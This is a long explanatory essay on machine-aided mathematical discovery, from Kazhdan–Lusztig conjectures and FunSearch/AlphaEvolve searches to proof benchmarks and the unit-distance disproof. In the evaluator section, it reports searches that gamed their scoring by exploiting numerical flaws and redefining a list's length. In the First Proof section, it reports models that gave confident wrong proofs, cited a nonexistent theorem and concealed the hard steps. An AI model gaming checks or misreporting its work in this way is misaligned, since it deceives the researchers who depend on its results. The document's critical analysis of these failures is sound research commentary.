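This recipe has the same weakness as the 2021 formula, because a person with only the graph doesn't know which decompositions are standard. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) proposes a way around this. A double shortcut is a shortcut for one decomposition followed by a shortcut for another. If two decompositions produce the same collection of double shortcuts in either order, they give the same polynomial, provided the smaller intervals are already settled. The new conjecture is that a chain of such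 agreements connects all the decompositions of an interval within a well-behaved class, called amazing. It concerns only the graph, not Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. Computers confirmed it for permutations of up to six numbers. In May 2026 Zannoni proved that the standard decompositions are all connected, but linking the remaining ones to them is still open.

### Advances by other routes

The results covering the longest intervals did not use hypercube decompositions. In *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026) proved that the graph determines the coefficient of q in every Coxeter group. Leonardo Patimo had already proved this for permutations and some other finite groups.

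Their theorem shows how to read the coefficient of q off the graph. The method starts with a few edges and, whenever the collection contains two neighbouring edges of a four-sided loop, adds the other two. The coefficient is the number of elements just below the top minus g, where g is the smallest number of starting edges from which this process eventually fills the whole graph. The interval from 0213 to 2301 has four permutations just below the top and g = 3, so the coefficient is 4 − 3 = 1, which agrees with the polynomial 1 + q. The team also used the theorem to prove the full conjecture for intervals up to length 6 in all Coxeter groups.

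*Flipclasses and Combinatorial Invariance for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) takes another approach, dividing the paths into smaller groups. A flip replaces two consecutive steps of a path with the other two-step route between the same permutations. A flipclass consists of all the paths reachable from a given path by repeated flips. In the interval from 012 to 210, flips turn any of the four three-step paths into any other, so those four form one flipclass, and the one-step path forms another. Each of these two flipclasses contains exactly one increasing path.

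Researchers hope to show that the shape of a flipclass always determines how many increasing paths it contains. Adding these counts over all the flipclasses would then give R̃, and combinatorial invariance would follow. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups* (2025), Esposito, Marietti and Stella extended the idea from permutations to other Coxeter groups. They showed that only finitely many kinds of flipclass need checking for a given number of steps, then checked them by computer. This settled the question for paths of up to seven steps for permutations, and up to six for Weyl groups, a larger family of Coxeter groups that includes the permutations.

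A later revision combined this with the theorem on the coefficient of q and reached length 12 for permutations. For an interval of length 11, R̃ contains only odd powers of q, and the coefficient of q¹¹ is always 1. The theorem of Barkley and colleagues covers the coefficient of q⁹, and the flipclass check covers those of q⁷ and lower powers. A general identity then extends the result from any odd length to the next even one. Without the 2026 theorem, the same argument stops at length 10.

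The proof up to length 12 covers every interval in S₅, where the longest has length 10, but not every interval in S₆, where the longest has length 15. It also explains less than a general argument would, because checking finitely many cases shows that the count of increasing paths is right in each of them but gives no reason to expect the same at length 13. The general claim about flipclasses was still unsettled in November 2026, according to *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026).

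An older approach also advanced. A special matching pairs permutations on neighbouring levels of an interval in a way that imitates multiplication by a simple swap. In 2003 Brenti conjectured that any special matching of an interval of permutations can be used to calculate the interval's polynomials. Caselli and Marietti (2026) proved this in June 2026 in *Special matchings, Brenti's conjecture, and the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture*. They also proposed an algorithm that starts from the graph alone, and showed that it always works for permutations if and only if combinatorial invariance is true for them. They described the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture as "widely open". By the end of September 2026, people had been working with the 2021 formula for nearly five years.

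### Murmurations and affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties

Another machine-aided pattern concerns elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, a curve's Frobenius trace is p minus the number of pairs (x, y) that satisfy its equation when only remainders after division by p matter. For p = 5, this curve has seven such pairs: (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 0), (2, 1), (2, 4), (3, 2) and (3, 3). Its trace is therefore 5 − 7 = −2. Each curve also has a rank, which measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has, and a conductor, a whole number that measures its complexity.

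Ju and Dong describe how researchers represented elliptic curves as vectors and trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model, to distinguish curves by rank. The classifier did well. To find out why, the researchers first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then took the curves of a given rank with conductors in a given range, averaged their Frobenius traces and plotted the averages. The averages rose and fell in waves, which the researchers named murmurations, after the flocks that starlings form.

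The classifier's output was only a guess at the rank. People found the waves, called murmurations, by asking why the guesses were good and then looking at a plot. Nina Zubrilina and other number theorists have since studied murmurations in depth as a theoretical problem. A phenomenon like this involves more than one statement, so it has no single date of proof.

The other case led to a theorem more quickly. Affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties are spaces that arise in arithmetic geometry. A team inspired by the 2021 method trained a model on them and recovered the virtual dimension formula, a classical result, which showed that the procedure could find something true. The project then produced a new theorem, a precise lower bound that Ju and Dong say filled an important gap in the theory.

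Ju and Dong also mention an earlier example from F-theory, a branch of string theory. Attribution on a logistic regression model led researchers to a new conjecture about when a symmetry group called E₆ appears, and people later proved it.

The fastest case is also the one with the best-documented timing. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. They wanted pairs of permutations that maximize a certain number attached to the interval between them. The system produced a program that did well for the sizes they tested. Within a few days the mathematicians understood why it worked and could prove that the pattern continues for every power of 2.

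| Case | Pattern | Conjecture | First proof after the pattern | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knots: signature and natural slope | 2021 | 2021, after a false first version | 2021, in the same project | Proved |
| Permutations: hypercube formula with 0 kept in place | 2021 | 2021 | 2021, in the same project | Proved |
| Permutations: combinatorial invariance | 2021 | 1980s, with a hypercube version in 2021 | March 2023, for elementary intervals only | Open |
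| Affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties: lower bound | After the 2021 paper | In the same project | In the same project, by May 2026 | Proved |
| Large hypercubes in Bruhat order | By January 2026 | In the same project | Within days | Proved |

### Why calendar time is weak evidence

Geordie Williamson worked on both the 2021 formula and the large hypercubes, so the third and fifth rows of the table compare the same mathematician on the same kind of object. The wait was days for the hypercubes but years for the formula. Ellenberg and colleagues credited their speed on the hypercubes to the program being easy to interpret. In 2021 the machine had only marked some nodes as important, and people had to work out what those nodes had in common. But the 2021 problem was also different, because few people had ever looked for large hypercubes, whereas mathematicians had failed to prove combinatorial invariance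 for almost forty years before the networks were trained. A readable program would probably not have made that proof easy.

Long waits for proof were normal in this field before machine learning. Kazhdan and Lusztig's positivity conjecture dates from 1979, and Ben Elias and Williamson proved it in 2014. Brenti's conjecture was open from 2003 to 2026. Five years isn't long by comparison. These cases support the claim that proof is slow in this area, and they give no sign that a machine-aided pattern made it much faster. But famous conjectures are a biased sample.

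Five calendar years are also not the same as five years of work, and the dates don't show how much of that time went on hard mathematics and how much on waiting for the right people to meet. The same few people worked on several of the projects: Marietti on shortcuts, flipclasses and special matchings, and Barkley and Gaetz on both elementary intervals and the coefficient of q. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* describes the second of Barkley and Gaetz's projects. They had worked on the conjecture since 2022. In 2025 they visited Sydney and discussed a new approach with Thomas Lam and others, but couldn't see how to make it work. Several months later Barkley started a job in Michigan and resumed the discussions with Lam. The proof came together when Barkley visited Gaetz in Berkeley.

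A stage can look slow simply because few people are working on it. Suppose ten people each spend a fifth of their time on a problem for five years, for a total of ten person-years. A hundred people working full time would do as much work in about five weeks, although research can't be divided among people so neatly.

The 2021 formula changed that number too. Gaetz recalls that it caused a lot of excitement, and Ellenberg and colleagues credit it with renewed interest in combinatorial invariance. Some of the later theorems may exist because of this attention, even though their proofs contain no hypercubes. If so, the machine-aided pattern was useful partly because it led people to choose an old question as worth their time, more than because it helped them prove the answer.

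The choice of cases distorts the comparison in both directions. Researchers tend to publish patterns they can turn into statements, preferably theorems. Patterns that nobody could interpret mostly go unrecorded, so the published waits are probably too short. But the 2021 team deliberately picked a famous open problem, which makes that wait longer than one would expect for an ordinary conjecture. Five rows are too few to tell which effect is larger.

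For combinatorial invariance, at least, proof was clearly the slow step once the pattern had become a precise conjecture. Someone would have to try a different prover on the same problem to learn whether this was because proofs are hard to find or because few people were looking. Something close to that test came in October 2026, when OpenAI released a manuscript produced by a model. Caselli and Marietti (2026) write in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* that the manuscript "claims to prove" the conjecture.

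## 2023 to 2026: programs that search for constructions

In some open problems, the goal is to find an object, such as a larger set with a certain property, a tighter packing of spheres or a graph that disproves a conjecture. Checking a proposed object is often easy even when finding one is hard, so a program called an evaluator, usually written by people, can score each proposal. Since 2023 several systems have combined an evaluator with a language model or another neural network that generates the proposals.

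The networks of 2021 predicted a quantity, and people had to work out what the prediction depended on. The newer systems produce a mathematical object, which often also supplies the proof. For example, a valid set of 512 vectors proves that the largest possible set has at least 512, though it doesn't show whether a larger one exists.

### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. It asks a language model for a program that builds the object, and never for the object directly. The loop runs as follows:

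1. People write the evaluator and a skeleton, which is a program that does the routine work and leaves one important function open. They also supply a first version of that function, which can be trivial.
2. The system picks two existing versions of the function, favouring those with high scores. It puts them in a prompt with the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third version with nothing under it.
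3. The language model writes the third version.
4. The evaluator runs the completed program and scores what it builds. The system discards programs that crash, take too long or build something invalid.
5. The system stores the surviving program with its score and goes back to step 2.

FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, with no special training on the problems. The results took about a million samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model makes little use of the mathematical context and mostly supplies varied programs, a few of which contain a good idea. To keep the programs varied, FunSearch evolves several separate populations. Every four hours it deletes the half of the populations whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the best program in a surviving population.

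### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors have a sum whose entries are all divisible by 3. In two dimensions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00 + 11 + 22 = 33, and both entries are divisible by 3. The largest cap set in two dimensions has four vectors. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. For eight dimensions, the search space contains around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, too many to try them all.

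The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the vector with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule, using priorities assigned by the open function. The trivial first version gives every vector the same priority. If ties go to the vector that comes first in dictionary order, the skeleton then collects exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, which gives 2⁸ = 256 in eight dimensions. The rule excludes any vector with a 2, because changing its 2s to 0s gives one vector already in the set, changing them to 1s gives another, and the three add up to zero.

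FunSearch evolved a priority function that produces a 512-element cap set in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. The team read the program and noticed that it compared entries at equal distances from the two ends of the vector. They used this pattern to write an explicit construction by hand.

A related problem is how fast the largest cap set grows as the dimension increases. If cₙ is its size in n dimensions, the capacity C is the supremum of cₙ^(1/n), roughly the growth factor per dimension. The new set gives a lower bound of only 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.18, below the known bound of 2.2180. That bound came from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, so the team also used FunSearch to look for admissible sets. It found one in 12 dimensions that raised the bound to 2.2184.

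People who read this program saw that it handled the 12 coordinates in four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged, a symmetry nobody had asked for. The team then searched only for sets with this symmetry, which made the search space small enough to work in 24 dimensions. FunSearch found a set of 237,984 vectors there, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after people had found a general rule by reading a program. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true capacity is still very uncertain.

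FunSearch works best when the evaluator can give partial credit. A cap set with 500 elements is better than one with 480, and the search can build on the larger set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that generating proofs falls outside the method's scope because it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof.

### PatternBoost and AlphaEvolve

PatternBoost, a method from 2024, works directly on the objects. As Ju and Dong describe it, a simple local search produces candidates, a neural network trains on those with the highest scores, and the network then generates new starting points for the next round of local search. PatternBoost found a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years. One counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, so nobody needs to extract a rule from it. But PatternBoost does not produce a short program that people can read, which makes it harder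 to get from one object to a general construction.

AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, returned to searching for programs and used stronger language models. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language. It can also optimize several scores at once and run evaluations that take hours. It needs thousands of samples from the language model, whereas FunSearch needed millions.

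People use it in two ways. In search mode, each evolved program is itself a search method. It has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates, but the evolved programs are difficult to interpret. In generalizer mode, the program must build an object of any size n, and the evaluator averages its performance over many sizes. This is harder, but a program that works for every n may contain a pattern that a person can understand and prove.

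### Results on 67 problems

The largest published test of AlphaEvolve is *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao. The team chose 67 problems, some already solved, and set out to report every one, including those they tried only briefly. This is unusual, and it lets readers know how many problems were attempted. According to the paper's summary, which gives no exact counts, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result in "most" cases and improved on it in "several".

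A count of the improvements would not measure their size. The kissing number is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593, while the upper bound is 868. On a problem of Erdős about overlapping functions, it lowered the upper bound from about 0.380927 to 0.380924.

The amount of human help also varied. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For n = 6, the set {0, 1, 4, 6} works. A set's score is its size squared divided by n, and lower is better, so this set scores 16/6 ≈ 2.67. The previous record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers whose differences include every number up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat that record without help, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for Singer difference sets, an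 established construction.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve's result | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in an autocorrelation inequality (upper bound) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | A description of a Newton-type search method |
| Difference sets (upper bound) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Code for Singer difference sets |
| Nikodym sets in a plane over a field of q elements, q a square (size) | About q² − q^(3/2) | Matched | The information that this size was possible |
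| Overlapping triangles of small total area, one rule for all n | Keich's construction | Fell short for large n at first; later extended Keich's rule to all n | Keich's construction as a starting point |

For the problem in the third row, AlphaEvolve without hints found only sets of size q² minus something like q log q. It soon found much smaller sets once the prompt included the achievable size, but not how to achieve it. Nobody can give that hint with confidence for an open problem.

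Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. They conclude that it excels at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, which nobody had found because trying the right combination of standard ideas took too long. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It sometimes struggled when the score did not improve smoothly.

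For problems of the first kind, searching was the slow step, and AlphaEvolve made it cheap. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and beating the published bound on the autocorrelation problem cost a few dollars in language-model calls. But most of the 67 problems could be restated as maximizing or minimizing a number, so the success rate doesn't carry over to mathematics in general. Finding a better object also doesn't necessarily give mathematicians insight. For an inequality related to the autocorrelation problem, the best function AlphaEvolve found has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is difficult even to plot.

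### A construction that other systems proved

In one case, machines took a result from pattern to formal proof. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to find a small one. Here the points lie in three-dimensional space over a finite field. Each coordinate is a remainder after division by a prime p, so the space has p³ points.

In generalizer mode AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The team passed the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof:

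p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points. The team checked formulas like this against the sizes of the sets the programs had built. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean. The earlier bound had the same first two terms, so only the smaller terms improved.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalise. The proof also gave only an approximate size for the construction, so the team couldn't compare it with exact counts. People had to check the proof by hand. They found that the construction was the same, except inside a three-dimensional part of the space, as one in a paper that the team hadn't supplied to AlphaEvolve.

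People contributed more of the mathematics for Nikodym sets in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve's construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument and got a better bound than AlphaEvolve's. Tao wrote this up in a separate paper.

### Writing an evaluator that can't be cheated

A search maximises its score, which often differs slightly from what the mathematician wanted. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve found extremely irregular functions for which the estimates were wrong and the scores impossibly high. The team recognised that the scores were impossible because they understood the problem. They later recommended using step functions with steps of a fixed width to prevent such errors.

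The evaluator also affects how well a search works when the search isn't exploiting flaws in the scoring. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch each other. A score based on the distances between the cylinders gave faster and better results than the more obvious score, the number that touch, because distances measure progress toward a solution and a count gives no credit for near misses.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how mathematicians deal with these difficulties. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, built a new interface for AlphaEvolve and gave it to 11 senior mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe. Over three months, the participants ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves. The researchers analysed the logs, and two of them independently coded the messages and interviews.

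The participants rarely knew exactly what to ask for at first. They typically ran short experiments, looked at the results, changed the evaluator and tried again before starting a run of several days. The paper calls this "intentmaking". One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team thought the search was failing because the score didn't reflect how close it was to managing with one fewer hyperplane. The participant suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99 per cent is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The team member then proposed a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through imperfect solutions but still prefer complete ones.

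The search often exploited loopholes, even though an automated critic checked for known ones before each run. In one experiment it redefined what the length of a list meant. Participants rarely read the evolved programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They judged whether progress was real from score charts, pictures and the objects themselves.

Bäuerle and colleagues argue that this human work of setting objectives, spotting cheats and extracting meaning is now the bottleneck. Their evidence makes that plausible, but it comes mainly from what participants said and did, and doesn't show what share of the total time each stage took. The researchers were also studying their own tool. Participants had no strict limits on computing, so waiting for machines may have mattered less than it would elsewhere. The trial led to several papers, including the one on large hypercubes in Bruhat order.

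### Lehmer's problem: the machine helps to build the evaluator

In *Breaking the high-degree barrier in Lehmer's problem with a human-AI discovery loop* (October 2026), Chervonyi, Gukov and Luong describe working with Google's Gemini models in a programming environment where the AI agent could write software, run it on large clusters and analyse the results. The agent therefore helped to build the search and the evaluator, whereas people set up both in most AlphaEvolve experiments.

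In 1933 Lehmer posed what is now called Lehmer's problem, which is whether the Mahler measure of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be greater than 1 but as close to 1 as one likes. The Mahler measure is the absolute value of the polynomial's leading coefficient times the absolute values of all its roots outside the unit circle. For x² − 3x + 1 the roots are about 2.618 and 0.382, so the measure is about 2.618. The smallest known value above 1 is about 1.17628, from a polynomial of degree 10 that Lehmer discovered.

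Mathematicians had searched systematically only up to degree 180. An evaluator for higher degrees has to reject trivial variants of known polynomials. For example, replacing x by x² in Lehmer's polynomial gives a polynomial of degree 20 with the same Mahler measure. Multiplying Lehmer's polynomial by a cyclotomic polynomial of degree 10 does the same, because all the roots of a cyclotomic polynomial lie on the unit circle. Such variants quickly dominated the evolutionary search until the team penalised them. A separate program did the exact checks so that they didn't delay the search.

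Five search methods produced polynomials for 824 even degrees up to 2,000. Published values existed for 91 degrees, and the searches matched 85 and improved 6. Five of the six were above degree 180, where nobody had searched systematically. The sixth, at degree 178, lowered the measure from 1.25205 to 1.25163.

The more interesting result came from looking at the coefficients, which repeated in short blocks. Multiplying by a suitable cyclotomic polynomial made most of them cancel. The polynomial of degree 188, for example, became

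x¹⁹⁴ + x¹⁸³ + x¹⁰⁸ + x⁹⁷ + x⁸⁶ + x¹¹ + 1.

This comes from substituting X = x¹¹ and Y = x⁸⁶ into a two-variable polynomial that David Boyd studied in 1981. From degree 30 upwards, 95.5 per cent of the best polynomials reduced to six or seven terms in this way, nearly all of them from Boyd's polynomial. Chervonyi and colleagues turned the pattern into a construction with five parameters. For every even degree from 12 to 2,000, it gives a polynomial that doesn't factor and has a measure below Boyd's limiting value of about 1.25543.

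The construction holds or ties the record for 99.6 per cent of these degrees, but most of them had no earlier record. Lehmer's question is still open. The best values rise towards 1.25543 as the degree grows, which the paper presents as evidence that the measure can't approach 1. That evidence is weak, because at degree 1,000 there are more than 10³⁴⁹ candidates even with small coefficients, and the search could easily miss an isolated exception.

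People chose the problem and contributed mathematical knowledge about where to look. The agent wrote and tested solvers, launched the large searches and helped analyse the results. The paper credits "human and AI researchers" jointly with compressing the repeated blocks into a formula. People noticed the symmetry in the FunSearch case, but here the step from examples to a general rule, which matters most for judging autonomy, can't be assigned to either the people or the agent.

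## 2024 to August 2026: models that settle problems posed by people

For the Kakeya sets, Google's models found a construction and proved that it works for every suitable prime. In other projects since 2024, companies have given models statements written by people and asked for complete proofs. We can learn little about a model's autonomy from a correct proof unless we know who chose the problem, what help people gave, who checked the answer and how many other problems the model failed to solve.

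### Olympiad problems in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth 7 points each. The organisers already have solutions, so a model can't discover a new theorem there, but the number of problems it solves is always out of six.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. A language model suggests next steps, and a search procedure explores sequences of them. Whenever Lean accepts a proof, the system trains on it, so it can learn from statements that come without proofs. Another model supplied about 80 million training statements by translating problems from ordinary language into Lean. For a hard problem, AlphaProof also generates many variants and trains on those before it returns to the original.

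At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had nine hours in total.

A year later, models no longer needed the translation. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), one of its general-purpose reasoning models scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad in July 2025, a gold-medal score. Google's Deep Think got the same score. Both wrote their answers in ordinary mathematical prose within the students' time limit, and both failed on the sixth problem. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its own.

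### October 2025: Erdős problems that people had already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the public list of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted his post, and DeepMind's chief executive called the episode embarrassing.

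Finding a forgotten solution is useful to mathematicians, but it is literature search, not proof. Formal verification would not have prevented the mistake, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

### First Proof: unpublished problems

One way to rule out literature search is to use problems whose solutions have never been published. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians did this with ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They published the questions in February 2026 with the answers encrypted, and released the answers about a week later.

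Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues limited the experiment to the last and best-specified part of research, after someone has found the question and the right framework. They did not formally grade the attempts. In their preliminary tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

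The rules for this first round barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, but nobody could verify that participants had followed them. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on all ten problems and first counted six answers as probably correct. It then withdrew its answer to problem 2, leaving at least five. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, had asked it for clearer arguments after experts commented, and had chosen the best of several attempts at some problems. Deciding which strategy looks fruitful takes mathematical judgment, so the result reflects the staff's work as well as the model's.

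For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. They accepted only publicly available models and "harnesses", programs that call a model many times and check or combine its answers. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours, with no further contact. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received the same prompt for every problem, which asked only for a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations.

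Thirty specialists then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if a specialist could correct any error without a referee checking the correction. A correct proof passed even if its citations were terrible.

ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, gave passing answers to six of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA harness each gave five, and a Princeton harness, which had technical faults, gave one. Seven problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that one too. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*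 gives the best score as "six or seven".

Before choosing the ten problems, the organisers tried several models on the candidates, and those models solved none of the ten within 30 minutes. The selection therefore left out problems that were easy for models at the time, so these scores are not a success rate for ordinary research questions.

The people who contributed the problems also recorded how long the solutions had taken them:

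| Problem | Time people spent | Systems that passed | Cheapest passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 | $13 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 | $13 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 | None |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 | $313 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months, by two people | 2 of 3 | $11 |

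The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the models could solve it. ChatGPT solved the lattice problem, which had taken Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy months, for $11, but no system made substantial progress on the geometry problem, which had taken Larry Guth much less time. The comparison is unfair to Greene and McCoy, though, because they spent part of those months trying to prove a different conjecture before they realised that they could prove a stronger result. The models were given that result as a finished statement. This suggests that some of the time people appear to spend on a proof is spent finding the right thing to prove.

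Wrong answers often hid the difficult step. For the geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from one of Guth's papers that would have settled the question almost immediately, but the paper contains no such theorem. Other answers proved the routine parts in great detail and then claimed that the crucial part followed from standard arguments. Only an expert would notice this. Mohammed Abouzaid considered the difficulty of checking the solutions one of the main findings, according to Harvard FAS.

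A third round followed in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages and negative marks for wrong answers, which were meant to encourage systems to leave problems unanswered when unsure. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888. On its own, Astra solved seven for $36. Every problem had at least one correct solution, but the one system that used a model with published weights solved none. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, did leave some problems unanswered.

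*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Comparisons with results from outside the official tests are even less reliable. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second round. But a model rather than a specialist verified nine of the answers, and the tenth was only a partial result. The human solutions had also been public since June.

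### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Counting pairs at a longer distance in the grid can give more. In the grid of whole-number points, every point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and the two numbers in each sum can be swapped or made negative. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1 and gives about 8n pairs.

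Multiplying 65 by 17 doubles the number of partners to 32, but the distance also grows, so the grid has to be larger before most points have all their partners. The best choice for each n gives about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent tends to 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. More exactly, for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs should be less than n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

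On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1. OpenAI had been testing the model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems.

#### From grids to number fields

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The proof starts from Erdős's grid. A grid point (a, b) can be written as a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. If a and b are whole numbers, this is a Gaussian integer. Two points are distance 1 apart if their difference has absolute value 1.

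Factorisation produces numbers of this kind. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing the second by the first gives (3 − 4i)/5. Each further prime that splits into two factors adds another two-way choice, which doubles the number of differences but also makes the denominators larger. With 5 and 13, for example, the denominator can be 65.

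Erdős's construction uses more and more primes in a fixed number system, while the model's uses a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, called number fields. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, so a prime can split into two factors there. In a field of degree 2f, a suitable prime splits into 2f factors, which form f pairs. Each pair gives a choice of factor, so the number of differences with absolute value 1 can grow exponentially with f while the denominator stays the same.

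To get back to the plane, the proof goes through these steps:

1. Write each element of the field as a list of f complex numbers. The proof uses fields in which an element with absolute value 1 in one place on the list has absolute value 1 in every place.
2. Take a grid of such elements, and keep those for which every number on the list is at most some fixed size.
3. Add one of the many differences with absolute value 1 to an element. Unless the element was close to the limit, the result is still in the collection.
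4. Keep only one number from each list. Each element becomes a point in the plane, and each of the pairs from step 3 is exactly distance 1 apart.

Both the number of points and the number of pairs grow exponentially with f. Suppose there are at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ pairs, with B greater than A. Then n points have at least n^(log B/log A) pairs, where the exponent is fixed and above 1. If A were 100 and B were 110 (invented values), the exponent would be about 1.02.

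The argument could fail as f grows for two reasons. The number of differences has to be divided by the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the field. The elements also spread out as the field's discriminant grows, so fewer of them fit within the fixed limit. In 1964 Golod and Shafarevich showed that there are infinite sequences of fields, called class field towers, in which the discriminant grows slowly enough. One can also require chosen primes to split completely at every stage of the tower.

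The model's original proof used many primes. After reading it, Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, noticed that one prime was enough, and the companion paper uses the prime 101. Its simple choices give an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's separate paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). This is still well below 4/3. Because log log n grows slowly, the new sets overtake Erdős's grid only when n is enormous.

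#### What the model was given

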